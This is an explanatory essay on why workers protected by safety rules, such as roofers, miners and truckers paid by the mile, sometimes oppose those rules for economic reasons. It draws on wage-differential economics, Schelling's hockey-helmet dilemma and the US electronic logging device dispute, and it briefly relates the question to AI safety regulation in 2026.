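# When the people safety rules protect oppose those rules for economic reasons

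## What it means for protected people to oppose a safety rule

Workplace safety rules restrict how people do dangerous jobs so that fewer of them die, fall ill or get hurt. Most workers covered by such rules want them. In some trades, though, workers have argued, marched and lobbied against rules meant to protect them, often because the rules would cut their pay or hours, or eliminate their jobs. A similar conflict may now arise over artificial intelligence, as governments write safety rules for a technology that more and more people earn their living from.

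A hypothetical roofer is paid by the area he covers and makes $240 in a normal eight-hour day. A new regulation requires him to wear a harness clipped to an anchor. Moving the anchor along the roof takes an hour a day, so he covers an eighth less and makes $210. The harness may one day save his life, but it costs him $30 each day he works, so he speaks against the rule at the regulator's hearing. A coworker who wears the same harness but is paid by the hour loses no pay.

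The harness regulation is a protective rule, meaning a law or regulation that aims to reduce harm to a named group. At work, that group is usually the people who must follow the rule. Both roofers belong to the protected group, the people whose injury, illness or loss the rule aims to prevent. Piece pay divides them. It is pay by output (per mile, ton, delivery or area of roof), so slower work earns less. Opposition means anything a member of the protected group does to stop, weaken or get round the rule, so a roofer who hates the harness but wears it anyway does not count as opposing it.

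### Three forms of opposition

Some workers oppose a safety rule publicly by testifying, writing to the regulator, talking to reporters or marching. Historians and journalists know this form of opposition best because it leaves a record of names and stated reasons. That record still needs careful reading, because employers may be listening when workers speak in public.

Others break the rule quietly, for example by unclipping the harness once the foreman has gone. Hardly anyone records this, so it tends to surface only in accident files. The American Prospect cites a 2017 study from the US Centers for Disease Control that counted at least 63 fatal falls in oil and gas extraction between 2005 and 2014. Fall protection was compulsory in 86 percent of them, but the workers were using it in only 44 percent of those cases, and often they had not anchored it or not worn it properly. These figures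 don't distinguish workers who refused a harness from workers whose employers never provided one, so they give only an upper limit on quiet rule-breaking.

The most demanding form of opposition is organising to repeal the rule through petitions, lawsuits, lobbying or strikes. Individual workers rarely have the money, staff and lawyers this takes, so whenever workers appear in a repeal campaign, it is worth finding out who paid for it.

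The same person can break a safety rule and still support it. Our roofer might unclip the harness every afternoon and still vote to keep the harness rule. Economists can explain this combination with a fairly simple model.

### Standard, inspection, penalty

In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) writes workplace safety standards, inspects workplaces, and proposes penalties for employers who break the standards. According to the Department of Labor's *Safety and Health Standards* (2024), inspectors come without notice and go first to places with imminent danger, then to those with deaths or hospitalisations, then to those where workers have complained. Employees must follow the rules that apply to their own conduct, but OSHA cites the employer, who must generally supply protective equipment free of charge.

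Inspections are rare. EHS Today's *Workplace Death, Injury Rates Still Too High* summarises a yearly count by the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions. In the 2025 fiscal year there were 1,651 federal and state inspectors for 12 million workplaces, and federal OSHA had enough staff to visit each workplace under it once every 191 years. The average federal penalty for a serious violation was $4,678. The AFL-CIO campaigns for stricter enforcement and picks its comparisons accordingly, but even with twice as many inspectors and twice the average penalty, inspections would still be rare and penalties low. On most days no inspector visits, so whether anyone on a roof clips on to a safety line depends on the people working there.

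Workers can legally ask for a safety inspection, take part in it, and petition for new standards. In narrow circumstances they can also refuse a task. *Death by inequality*, from the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that argues for stronger worker power, describes the case behind that right. At a Whirlpool plant in Ohio, a foreman ordered two men onto a wire mesh 20 feet above the factory floor, 12 days after a colleague had died in a fall from it. They refused, and the company disciplined them. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the right to refuse, but it applies only where the danger is death or serious injury, the worker has already asked the employer to fix it, and there is no time to get an inspector in. A worker who suffers retaliation has 30 days to complain and may then wait years for a remedy. Such limited protection is a reason for caution when reading statements in which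 employees side with their employer against a safety rule.

All of this assumes the worker has an employer. The OSH Act, the 1970 law behind OSHA, does not cover self-employed people. If the law had treated our roofer as self-employed, OSHA's standard would not have protected him, and no one would have owed him a free harness. The Act also leaves most mining and much of transport to other agencies, and some of their rules do cover the self-employed. Limits on driving hours, for example, apply to company drivers and to owner-drivers, who are self-employed truckers who own their trucks. A haulage firm can absorb the cost of a shorter day or pass it on to customers before it affects drivers' pay, but an owner-driver bears the cost himself immediately.

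### AI safety rules in 2026

An AI safety rule is a rule meant to reduce harm from AI systems. These rules fall into roughly four kinds and, as of late 2026, range from binding law to draft bills.

Testing before release is already happening. *US to evaluate upcoming models* reports that in May 2026, leading American AI companies agreed to let a government task force examine their models before public release. The task force checks whether the models pose risks to cybersecurity or biosecurity, or could help with chemical weapons.

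The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that two Republican congressmen proposed in July, would require developers of the most advanced AI models to report serious incidents to the government and undergo independent audits (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The bill has not become law, and its sponsors have since revised it.

Limits on use forbid particular applications of a model without restricting the model itself. The European Union's AI Act, for example, bars employers from using AI to infer their workers' emotions, except for medical or safety purposes.

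The bluntest kind of safety rule is a pause in building. New York has blocked new large data centres for up to a year, a moratorium that ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026) attributes to worries about the environment and the power grid. It is an AI safety rule only in a broad sense, because it was not a response to dangerous models, but it has the same effect on the income of people who build data centres as a pause that was.

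These rules are getting stronger. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that until mid-2026, most of the ambitious state bills had failed and the laws that passed stayed close to existing industry practice. By early December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) counted three serious federal bills in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and one of them, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before a model is released. The White House has also given developers of the most advanced models until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

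Like a workplace safety rule, a rule on testing AI models has a standard, someone to check it and a sanction. But it protects far more people than a harness rule, which protects the people who wear harnesses. The AI rule binds a handful of companies and protects almost everyone, including people with an AI-dependent livelihood, meaning an income that would fall if AI were slowed, restricted or made more expensive. These people are in the position most like our roofer's.

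### Workers usually defend the rules

Usually, employers ask the government to loosen a safety rule and unions try to stop them. The truckers, builders, miners and delivery riders in the later sections were chosen because they resisted safety rules, so their cases don't show how common such resistance is among workers.

In January 2017, for example, the federal Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) issued a stricter rule for metal and nonmetal mines. It required a competent person to check each working place for hazards before miners started there, and the operator to keep a written record of every hazard found. Mining companies and their trade associations had said the rule was costly and impractical and would slow production. That autumn, under a new presidential administration, the agency proposed to let the check take place as miners began work and to stop requiring a record of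 hazards that the operator fixed promptly.

The United Steelworkers, which represents workers at some of these mines, objected in comments filed that November and quoted in Monforton (2017). The union called the timing of the checks "clearly less protective." The agency had argued that operators would fix more hazards if they did not have to write them down. The union answered that operators already had enough reason to fix hazards, beginning with respect for human life, and that a written record might push them to look for the cause of any hazard that recurred.

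MSHA went ahead in 2018, and the Steelworkers and the United Mine Workers sued. They relied on an unusual provision of the Mine Act, which forbids any new standard that reduces the protection miners already have, even if the new standard is more efficient. In *United Steel v. Mine Safety and Health Administration* (2019), the D.C. Circuit found that the agency had not explained how letting miners into an unchecked area could protect them as well as checking it first. The court also cited against the agency what the Labor Department's lawyers had said in 2017, while defending the stricter rule in another court, that a careful person does not test a ladder after climbing half the rungs. The stricter rule came back into force on September 30, 2019, according to MSHA's *Examinations of Working Places in Metal and Nonmetal Mines*.

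Many tall fixed ladders on industrial sites have a metal cage around them, which looks reassuring but does not reliably stop a fall. In 2016 OSHA required fixed ladders of more than 24 feet to have either a harness system that catches the climber, or a rail or cable that the climber hooks onto and that locks in a fall. New ladders had to have one of these systems after a short phase-in, and old ones by November 18, 2036. In July 2025 three trade associations for the oil, refining and chemical industries petitioned OSHA to undo this requirement. OSHA's *Walking-Working Surfaces* (2026), a proposal published on April 6, would remove the 2036 deadline, so that a caged ladder could stay as it is until it wears out. New and replacement ladders would still need one of the two systems, although OSHA also asked for comment on dropping that requirement.

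OSHA expects little extra risk because, it says, the change affects only ladders between 24 and 30 feet that would have stayed in use past the deadline. But it concedes that it cannot tell how many of the deaths and injuries the 2016 rule was meant to prevent would occur on those ladders. The unions think the risk is clear. In their comment, the Steelworkers cited the death of David Roy, a member who had a heart attack on a caged ladder at a Dow Chemical plant in Michigan in 2011 and fell roughly 30 feet. The union believes that a harness or rail would have held him until help came. That is plausible, but it is one case, and the national statistics are too poor to settle the matter. For most years, they do not separate fixed ladders from other kinds.

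It is clearer who is on each side of the ladder rule change than how risky the change is. The schedule from OSHA (2026) for the August 24 hearing listed the petroleum and refining associations in the morning. It listed the Railroad Signalmen, the public employees' union AFSCME, the Steelworkers and the Laborers' health and safety fund in the afternoon, and all four oppose the change. UE's *Respiratory Protections for Workers Under Threat* (2026) reports that unions have also fought a parallel plan to drop medical evaluations for workers who wear certain respirators.

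These comments support only limited conclusions. Union officials wrote them, and most American workers have no union to write for them. More importantly, both rules cost the workers concerned little. The mine operator arranges the examination and the plant owner pays for the rail on the ladder, while the person who climbs it earns the same wage as before. The comments show that unions defend protection when the employer pays, but not what the same unions would do if the money came out of their members' pay.

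### Objecting to safety and objecting to the bill

The ladder dispute is largely about money. The petitioners estimated the cost at more than $1.2 billion for some 22,000 ladders, which OSHA calculated as $55,000 a ladder. 3M, which belongs to one of the petitioning associations and also sells fall protection, told OSHA that the market price was between $1,000 and $3,000. Each side has a commercial reason to prefer its own number, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the two estimates cover different work.

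Besides citing cost, the petition claimed that the new equipment could make employees less safe. MSHA had similarly presented reduced recordkeeping as a benefit to miners. People who dislike paying for a rule, including workers, often argue that it does not work, and some of them sincerely believe it.

One way to tell economic objections from others is to keep the rule and change who pays for it. Suppose the contractor starts paying our roofer by the hour, or adds $30 a day for the time spent moving anchors. If he now wears the harness without complaint, he had objected to losing wages. If he still refuses, perhaps he thinks the rope will trip him, or he resents an official telling him how to do a job he has done for 20 years. More money won't resolve either complaint, though a better harness might resolve the first.

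The test works only if the worker is actually compensated. A contractor can add $30 for anchor time and then cut the rate per square metre enough to take the $30 back, and the roofer will notice. He may also have learned to expect this, and so oppose the rule even when the regulator promises that the contractor will pay. Workers' statements at a hearing are therefore weak evidence of what they object to, much weaker than how they act once someone else has actually covered the cost.

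## Why workers may refuse protection alone and vote for it together

Often a worker bears the full cost of a safety rule and has to weigh lost income against a smaller chance of dying on the job. Whether the rule benefits him overall depends on how much extra he already earns for taking the risk and on whether the rule also slows his competitors.

### Extra pay for danger

In *Inequalities Arising from the Nature of the Employments Themselves*, part of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith observed that a blacksmith seldom earned as much in twelve hours as a coal miner did in eight, although the blacksmith was a craftsman and the miner only a labourer. Smith's explanation was that the miner's work was dirtier, more dangerous and done underground. Economists call the extra pay for a dangerous job, compared with a similar safe one, a compensating wage difference.

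Thaler and Rosen (1976), in *The Value of Saving a Life*, turned Smith's observation into a model in which a worker sells his labour and buys safety by accepting a lower wage. In the simplest version, an accident has probability p and costs the worker a share k of his wage, and he can insure against the loss at a fair price. If a perfectly safe job pays C, a risky one has to pay C / (1 − pk) to attract workers. For example, a job with a one in ten chance of losing half the wage has to pay $50,000 a year to leave the worker with the same money, on average, as a safe job at $47,500.

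Insurance does not make up for pain or death, though, and some people dread them more than others. Once the model allows for this, workers sort themselves into jobs by how much risk they will accept. Firms that would have to spend the most to make a job safer offer higher pay instead, and they hire the people least averse to the risk, according to Kniesner and Viscusi (2022) in *Compensating Differentials for Occupational Health and Safety Risks*. A rule that makes such a job safer also removes the reason for its extra pay, and the people who hold the job are disproportionately those who preferred the pay to more safety.

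The best evidence that wages fall when work becomes safer comes from American factories. Between 1987 and 1997, OSHA randomly chose plants in high-risk industries for surprise inspections. Lee and Taylor (2017), in *Randomized Safety Inspections and Risk Exposure on the Job*, linked the inspections to confidential Census payroll data for some 65,700 plants. An inspection cut the risk of death at a plant by about half, and production workers' wages then fell by two to three percent. So the hourly roofer who lost nothing when the harness rule took effect might still lose a little later, as the going wage for safer roofing gradually falls.

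Economists still dispute how common extra pay for dangerous work is. Lavetti (2023), in *Compensating Wage Differentials in Labor Markets*, wrote that estimates of it have faced "persistent credibility challenges." Peter Dorman and Les Boden criticise the evidence much more strongly in *Risk without reward*, a paper for the Economic Policy Institute. They argue that most studies assign each worker the average death rate of a whole industry or occupation, leave out fatal diseases, and fail to separate pay for danger from the higher wages that some industries pay anyway. Nursing assistants are injured at more than twice the average rate, yet their median pay is barely above the poverty line for a family of four. Where studies find extra pay, white, native-born and unionised workers get more of it than Black, immigrant and nonunion workers.

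The argument resumed in January 2026, when a New York Times article stated as fact that workers demand higher wages for deadlier jobs. A blog post, *The myth of wage compensation for hazardous work rears its ugly head* (2026), objected that there was no evidence for this. Commenters replied with newer studies, and one critic of those studies conceded that Alaskan fishing crews may well earn extra for the danger, since everybody there knows the risk and good workers are scarce. Smith himself made an exception for common sailors, who in his day earned no more than labourers in port. He attributed this to young men's hopes of making a fortune at sea.

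Random inspections are stronger evidence than the surveys that Dorman and Boden mostly criticise, but the inspections cover only factories. Probably some workers, especially those with bargaining power, receive extra pay for danger, while many receive none. Workers without this extra pay can't lose it when a rule makes the job safer, so they lose out only if the rule also slows them down or leaves them with less work.

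### When a rule leaves a worker better off

On a purely financial reckoning, a worker gains from a safety rule when

V × r + B > L

Here r is the fall in his yearly risk of death, and V is the value he places on that fall, in a unit explained below. B is the extra income he earns each year because pay rates rise, and L is the income he would lose at the old rates.

Economists call V the value of a statistical life. It measures what people would pay for small reductions in risk, not the price of a person. If each of 100,000 workers would give up $130 a year to reduce his own risk of death by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $13 million to prevent one expected death, so V is $13 million. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) puts the figure at $13.2 million for 2023 and $14.2 million for 2025. Most estimates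 of V come from compensating wage differences, so doubts about those differences apply to V too.

In a hypothetical example with round numbers, a trucker earns $0.60 a mile, averages 60 miles an hour and drives 13 hours a day, 250 days a year. A new rule, similar to U.S. limits on truckers' driving hours, stops him after 11 hours. He drives 120 fewer miles a day, which costs him $72 a day, or $18,000 of his $117,000 annual pay. Suppose the shorter day lowers his yearly risk of death by 5 in 100,000. At $13 million per life, that reduction is worth $650 a year to him, so the rule leaves him $17,350 a year worse off.

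Even a far more effective rule would leave our trucker much worse off. According to Kniesner and Viscusi, about 14 of every 100,000 full-time workers in transport and warehousing died on the job in 2019. Eliminating a risk of that size would be worth roughly $1,800 a year to him, a tenth of what he loses. Truckers may face more danger than the sector as a whole, but hardly ten times as much.

The rate per mile matters much more. If the limit applies to every driver, each truck moves less freight in a day, and customers may have to pay more for delivery. An 18 percent rise in his rate, to just under 71 cents, would bring his pay for 11 hours to within a dollar of what he used to earn for 13, and he would keep the added safety.

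He would also have two more hours a day to himself, or 500 hours a year, which the formula ignores. If he values each hour at $35 or more, the rule is worth having even at the old rate. He earns $36 an hour driving, so a driver who badly wants to be home in the evening could sincerely favour the limit, and so could one with a truck loan to repay sincerely oppose it.

But no driver can get the 18 percent by himself. If he alone stops after 11 hours, customers will give the remaining freight to someone who still drives 13 hours for 60 cents a mile.

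### Schelling's hockey players

In 1969 Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins suffered a brain injury when a hockey stick struck his head, and Newsweek looked into why professional players did not wear helmets. Many thought helmets would put them at a disadvantage, and others feared ridicule. One player said it was foolish to play without a helmet but did so "because the other guys don't", and added that nobody would mind if the league made everyone wear one. Green's teammate Don Awrey vowed to start wearing a helmet whatever anyone said, but the economist Thomas Schelling noted that Awrey still played without one in televised games.

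*Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (Schelling, 1973) uses hockey players as an example of a choice in which each person's result depends on how many others choose the same way. In a made-up example, a player without a helmet gains an edge worth 3 points over opponents who wear one, and they lose 3. The risk of injury lowers his own total by 2. The table gives one player's total.

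| | Everyone else wears a helmet | Everyone else is bareheaded |
|---|---|---|
| He wears a helmet | 0 | −3 |
| He is bareheaded | +1 | −2 |

Each player scores one point more without a helmet, whatever the others do. So they all take their helmets off and score −2 each, when they could all have scored 0 by keeping them on. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Schelling then asked how many players would have to cooperate for the cooperators to benefit. If the gains and losses in the table change in proportion to the number of bareheaded opponents, a player in a helmet does better than −2 once more than a third of the league wears one. A voluntary pact among half the players would therefore leave its members better off than having no pact. It would probably not last, because each member could still gain a point by quitting. A rule with a penalty of more than one point would remove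 that incentive.

A rule can also change how wearing a helmet looks to others. Schelling noted that a player who chooses to wear one may look like a coward, but nobody thinks a baseball batter is timid for wearing a helmet the league requires. Similarly, roofers who clip on to a safety line may look nervous unless everyone has to do it.

This is thin evidence about actual hockey players. The most quotable player in Newsweek was anonymous. The economist Robert Frank wrote in a 2005 column carried by the Taipei Times that players almost always favour helmet rules in secret ballots, but he did not identify any ballot. The National Hockey League waited a decade after Green's injury to require helmets. According to EconPort's *Why do hockey players support helmet rules*, team owners worried that players in helmets would all look alike and be harder to market. The rule covered only players who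 joined from the 1979–80 season on, so the men already in the league, whose views would be the most interesting, never had to comply. The last player without a helmet retired after the 1996–97 season.

The logic still helps explain why a roofer would unclip his harness every afternoon but vote to keep the harness rule. If contractors hire whoever finishes fastest, he unclips because his rivals do, and he votes for the rule because it would keep them all from unclipping.

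The hockey comparison fits truckers less well. Hockey is a contest, so players lose nothing if they all give up the same edge. If all truckers drive less, they will earn less unless customers pay more, and customers might ship by rail instead. Truckers are therefore in a similar trap only if a binding limit would raise rates enough, which is much less likely if some of their competitors are exempt or can cheat.

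Schelling's simple model also treats the players as identical, but later in the article he lets them differ in how much they benefit from one another's restraint. In one example, the group's total gain is largest when everybody joins, but the 20 percent of members who benefit least end up worse off than if nobody had joined, unless the others share their gains with them. A rule can therefore leave most workers in a trade better off and still give a minority good reason to oppose it.

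### Frank's argument about relative income

Frank extended the hockey argument to wages. Suppose a man takes a risky job at $1,000 rather than a safer one at $900. Economists usually infer that he values the extra safety at less than $100. In his column, Frank suggests that the man may instead want the money to compete for a house near a good school, since a school is good only by comparison with others. A father who turns down the extra $100 loses the house to one who took it. When all the fathers take it, house prices go up and half the children still attend below-average schools, but every father now has a dangerous job. If that is what happens, a worker's support for a safety rule may be better evidence of how much he values safety than his choice of job.

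The argument depends on people comparing incomes more than they compare risks. Frank thinks they do. *Robert Frank's Reply to My Reply to*, part of an exchange with the economist David Friedman, lists health and safety among the things whose value to people depends least on what others have. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Relative Position* (2001), Frank and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein concluded that regulators undervalue safety, because a rule that costs everybody the same income leaves nobody worse off relative to others. They proposed raising the dollar values regulators assign to safety by 25 to 50 percent, an increase they called conservative.

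Other economists were not persuaded. Kniesner and Viscusi (2002) subtitled their reply, *A Cost-Benefit Analysis*, "Why Relative Economic Position Does Not Matter." *Three Questions About the Economics of Relative Position* reached the milder conclusion that, in theory, a concern for relative position could either raise or lower the value of safety rules.

For safety rules, a stronger reply to Frank is that workers differ. Kniesner and Viscusi report that workers with more assets choose safer jobs, and that better-paid workers receive more for taking on any given risk. A trucker with savings and one behind on his loan can therefore understand the same rule equally well and disagree about it. By Frank's reasoning, the indebted driver will be no further behind the others, but he needs the $18,000 for the bank and may not be thinking about the others at all.

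Frank's argument works best for a law that covers most workers, such as overtime pay, which he also discusses. It is weaker for a rule that covers only one trade, as most of the rules that workers have fought do. Truckers, for example, bid for houses against nurses, electricians and teachers, whose pay is not affected by a limit on driving hours. If freight rates stay the same, the limit lowers every trucker's income relative to theirs.

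### Three workers at the same hearing

Three truckers could give the same speech against a limit on driving hours for quite different reasons.

The first driver, Ann, opposes the limit because she prefers the money, though she knows the risk and could find other work. She would vote against the limit in a secret ballot, even if it bound every competitor, as long as she expected to end up poorer. If many drivers are like her, opposition should be strongest among those with heavy debts or little fear of danger. It should shrink if someone makes up the lost pay, and persist if the rule takes effect and rates don't rise.

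Bill is in Schelling's trap. He won't be the only driver to stop after 11 hours, but he would welcome a limit that everybody obeyed. If he speaks against this particular limit, he probably expects other drivers to falsify their records, or customers to refuse to pay more. You can recognize drivers like Bill because they complain more about cheats and exemptions than about the limit itself, and because they ask for stricter enforcement, which Ann would never do. Once inspectors enforce the rule and rates go up, these drivers' opposition should fade without compensation.

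Carl says what his employer wants to hear. A gap between what he says in public and what he says when his boss can't find out, such as in an anonymous survey or after he has changed jobs, would be evidence of this. Such opposition should be strongest where one company dominates the local labour market and weakest where a union protects people who speak up. A threat to close the workplace makes this evidence harder to interpret, because a worker who believes the threat has a sincere reason to object.

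Coal mining shows how an employer can acquire this kind of power. *What We Owe Our Coal Miners* (Lofaso, 2011) describes a contract that Performance Coal offered miners in West Virginia. The company owned the Upper Big Branch mine, where an explosion killed 29 men in 2010. A miner who signed got a higher hourly rate in return for a three-year commitment. If he quit early, even because the mine frightened him, he had to repay the extra money and could not work at another mine within 90 miles for a year.

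Where miners can act together, they seem to choose more safety. Under the United Mine Workers' national contract, a committee of miners can make the company clear any area the committee believes is in imminent danger, even though this stops production. Lofaso reports that about 26 percent of underground coal miners belonged to a union, but United Mine Workers members accounted for only 21 of 179 deaths, or 12 percent, between 2004 and 2009. The union supplied the death count, and the comparison doesn't account for differences between the mines. Still, the numbers fit the idea that miners want more protection than they dare to ask for individually.

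A real trade will include people like Ann, Bill and Carl, and one driver can partly resemble all three. A raise would win over both Ann and Bill, so a driver's response to one doesn't show which of them the driver resembles. The most useful evidence would be a private vote on a rule that everyone expects to bind the whole trade, but such votes are rare.

### Is it paternalism?

Critics of safety rules call them paternalistic and argue that the government should not stop an adult who understands a risk from accepting it for money. The US Supreme Court took a similar view in *Lochner v. New York* (1905), a precedent that lasted about three decades. The court struck down a limit on bakers' hours as an infringement of the right to "purchase and sell labor." Lochner, the bakery's owner, was arguing for his workers' freedom to work longer. Even so, Dorman and Boden point out, the court took care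 to say that baking had never been considered an unhealthy trade.

The objection is weak in Bill's case because he wants the limit but can't get it alone. A law that imposes it on him and his competitors gives him what he would have chosen. The objection doesn't apply to Carl, because he never made a free choice. Lofaso borrows a test from the philosopher Thomas Scanlon, under which a dangerous job is justified only on terms that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for "informed, unforced, general agreement." If a miner has only one employer in reach and would have to pay a bill if he quit, his agreement is largely forced.

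The dispute over paternalism is about how many workers are like Ann. Kniesner and Viscusi think that workers judge danger fairly well. In one sample, chemical workers' estimates of their risk matched the industry's recorded injury rate. But that evidence concerns injuries, which workers can see happening to colleagues, and they concede that data on deaths from slow occupational disease are very limited. A commenter under *The myth of wage compensation for hazardous work rears its ugly head* quotes a report on workshops that cut artificial stone for kitchen countertops, where the dust can ruin a worker's lungs over years. Safety officials visited more than a hundred of these workshops in six months and saw nobody wearing adequate breathing protection during the most dangerous tasks. Employers may not have supplied the equipment, but it is hard to believe that all those workers had weighed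 the risk and decided to take it.

Smith thought most people underrate the chance of loss, and he was probably right about dangers that take 20 years to appear. For falls and crashes, some workers surely are like Ann, and a safety rule does override their choice. Compensating them for the lost income answers most of their complaint, but not their objection to being told what to do.

Ann's consent also covers only herself. If she falls asleep in her thirteenth hour, she may kill people in other cars, who never agreed to the risk and get no share of her extra $72.

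## Limits on driving hours when truckers are paid by the mile

In 2017, crashes involving trucks killed 841 people inside the trucks and 3,920 people outside them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Hours of Service (HOS) Rule for Commercial Truck Drivers* (2020). In 2018, workers in truck transportation died on the job at eight times the average rate for all occupations. Limits on driving hours protect truckers and everyone else on the road, but truckers are the only ones who lose pay because of them.

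### From paper logs to electronic ones

American truckers may drive for at most 11 hours within the 14 hours after they come on duty, and must then take 10 hours off. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) sets and enforces these limits, which apply to some 3.4 million drivers.

For decades drivers recorded their own hours in paper logbooks. A driver could drive 13 hours and write down 11, and many did so for the extra miles. Others said their dispatchers' schedules left them no choice. Lockridge (2026) recalls in *How ATA Wants to Fix ELD Certification* that people in the industry called the logbooks "comic books."

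In 2012 Congress ordered most trucks to carry an electronic logging device, which connects to the engine, records driving time and sends it to roadside inspectors. The requirement took effect on December 18, 2017, and strict enforcement began the following April. Trucks with pre-2000 engines are exempt.

Electronic logging devices did not reduce the hours anyone could legally drive, so the Congressional Research Service took the complaints about them as a sign that some operators may have been routinely breaking the limit. Livestock haulers complained loudest because their business had come to depend on very long trips to feedlots and slaughterhouses. Congress repeatedly gave them waivers.

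### Unpaid hours at the warehouse

Truckers often wait hours for a warehouse to load or unload their trucks. Most are paid by the mile, so they earn nothing for this time. FreightWaves quotes a saying common among truckers: "If the wheels aren't turnin', you're not earnin'." The 14-hour window also keeps running while they wait.

The trucker in the earlier example earns 60 cents a mile and drives 60 miles an hour. If he spends five hours at docks, he has nine hours left for driving instead of 11, and he loses $72. With a paper log, he could have pretended that his day began when he left the last dock, but an electronic log shows that he drove there five hours earlier. One estimate cited by the Congressional Research Service puts the cost of unpaid waiting at $1,300 to $1,500 per driver per year, which this trucker would lose in about 20 such days.

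Small firms have a harder time avoiding waits at warehouses. A large carrier can keep spare trailers at a customer's warehouse, so its driver drops one trailer, hooks up another and leaves. An owner-driver usually can't afford spare trailers, so he has to wait while the warehouse loads or unloads the only one he has. The warehouse has little reason to hurry, since it doesn't pay for his time.

### What the owner-drivers said

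The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA), which represents small trucking businesses as well as drivers, led the opposition. Less than four weeks before electronic logging devices (ELDs) became compulsory, it asked FMCSA to exempt small-business truckers for five years (Cullen 2017, *OOIDA Seeks to Exempt 'Small-Business Truckers' from ELD Rule*). Twenty-five members of Congress backed the request in a letter (Cullen 2018, *Dozens of Congressmen Go to Bat for OOIDA ELD Exemption Request*). Another group, ELD or Me, planned a protest in Nashville in March 2018, hoping to get President Trump's attention.

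Marty DiGiacomo, who owned a small trucking company, gave the fullest version of the drivers' case to a House committee that November, speaking for the National Association of Small Trucking Companies (DiGiacomo, 2017). He said the device would cut drivers' pay and small companies' profits, and that owner-drivers would be buying something they didn't want or need. He also thought it would make them drive worse.

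His example came from the early 1990s, when he drove for a food company that already used electronic logs and could fire a driver for a second violation within a year. On a mountain road in Massachusetts, he got stuck behind a slow dump truck while his hours were running out. He edged over the centre line about five times, then overtook with barely enough room to avoid an oncoming vehicle. He still ran out of time just short of the restaurant. To finish the delivery, he moved forward a few feet at a time, stopping in the middle of the road each time before the device could register that he was driving.

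DiGiacomo's story shows how a strict time limit can make a driver take risks near the end of his day, though he was an employee afraid of losing his job, not a driver worried about pay by the mile. He also complained that the limit discouraged naps. Under the rules of the time, a rest shorter than eight hours didn't stop the 14-hour window, so a tired driver who pulled over for two hours lost two hours of it.

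OOIDA made the cost a larger part of its argument. In Senate testimony, its executive vice president, Lewie Pugh, put the total at roughly $2 billion and asked Congress to repeal the requirement or exempt small carriers with good safety records (Pugh (2020)). That averages less than $600 for each driver under the limits. Small firms may well have paid more, but a driver who had been working two illegal hours a day would lose $600 in pay in less than two weeks by giving up those hours, so the device was probably the smaller expense for him.

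Drivers also object to surveillance, and extra pay wouldn't necessarily settle that grievance. A federal court threw out an earlier version of the electronic logging requirement in 2011 because FMCSA had not addressed the risk that companies would use the devices to harass drivers. Karen Levy, who has written a book about truckers and the devices, argues in LPE Project's *Labor Under Many Eyes* that the requirement gave companies a base for much wider monitoring of their own. She compares it to a law requiring everyone to carry a phone, which in practice would mean a smartphone that also tracks them. In Truckers News' *New book considers the impact of electronic logging devices on drivers*, she says drivers took the requirement to mean that nobody trusted them to tell the truth. Many told her that the industry's real problems were unpaid waiting and low pay.

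### A level playing field

DiGiacomo accused large carriers of backing the device to hurt small competitors. He said they had openly admitted wanting to "level the playing field," but he didn't name a carrier that had said so.

Economists call this strategy raising rivals' costs. A company can profit from a rule that costs it money, as long as the rule costs its competitors more. Many of the largest carriers had installed electronic logs years before they had to, so the requirement cost them almost nothing. Their small competitors had to buy the device, and any that had been driving illegal hours had to stop. Large carriers could then expect to win some of the freight.

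The American Trucking Associations (ATA), the main lobby for large carriers, answers that the device does not reduce legal driving time. In FreightWaves' *Trucking groups clash over logging driver work hours*, the ATA accuses opponents of blaming the device for restrictions that come from the hours limits. It calls the device an objective record and says the device does not stop tired drivers from resting.

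Both accounts can be true. A carrier that obeys the limit loses business to one that ignores it, so it has both an honest and a commercial reason to want enforcement. Bill, the driver who would accept a limit if everybody obeyed it, is in the same position. But ATA doesn't address the spare trailers in its answer. Electronic logs hold everyone to the same 14 hours, and a carrier whose drivers rarely wait gets more paid miles out of those hours.

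The alliance also makes it hard to see this campaign as workers repeating what their bosses wanted to hear, since owner-drivers have no employer to please and the industry's largest employers were on the other side.

### Would the device prevent crashes?

In 2015 the Department of Transportation predicted that compulsory electronic logs would prevent 1,844 crashes, 562 injuries and 26 deaths a year. It assumed that drivers would obey the limits more often and therefore be less tired. Nobody knows how many crashes that reduction in tiredness would prevent. Investigators have no test for tiredness like the one for alcohol, and a National Academies panel found too little information to estimate reliably how many crashes tiredness causes.

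The best evidence at the time came from a study that FMCSA commissioned from Virginia Tech researchers. *Evaluating the Potential Safety Benefits of Electronic Hours-of-Service Recorders* (2014) compared trucks with and without electronic recorders at 11 carriers, over 15.6 billion miles. After adjusting for differences such as the carrier and the year, the researchers found that trucks with recorders had 11.7 percent fewer crashes overall. They found no statistically significant difference in fatigue-related crashes or in crashes serious enough to count in federal records, which they attributed to the small number of such crashes.

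The OOIDA Foundation focused on this gap in its *Review of FMCSA's Evaluating the Potential Safety Benefits of Electronic Hours-of-Service Recorders* (2014), arguing that if the recorder prevents crashes by reducing fatigue, the benefit should appear first in fatigue crashes. It also pointed out that nine of the 11 carriers had more than 1,000 trucks, while 97 percent of American fleets have 20 or fewer.

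The point about size is sound, because data from large fleets can't show how an owner-driver reacts to losing income. But the evidence didn't justify the foundation's conclusion that the recorders had no effect on fatigue crashes. The foundation's own table implies that trucks with recorders had about a fifth fewer fatigue crashes per mile before any adjustment, and the adjusted comparison was too imprecise to show whether the recorders helped. Excluding a twelfth carrier was sensible, despite the foundation's objection, because that carrier had given recorders mostly to new drivers, who could crash more often for reasons unrelated to the recorders.

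### What happened after December 2017

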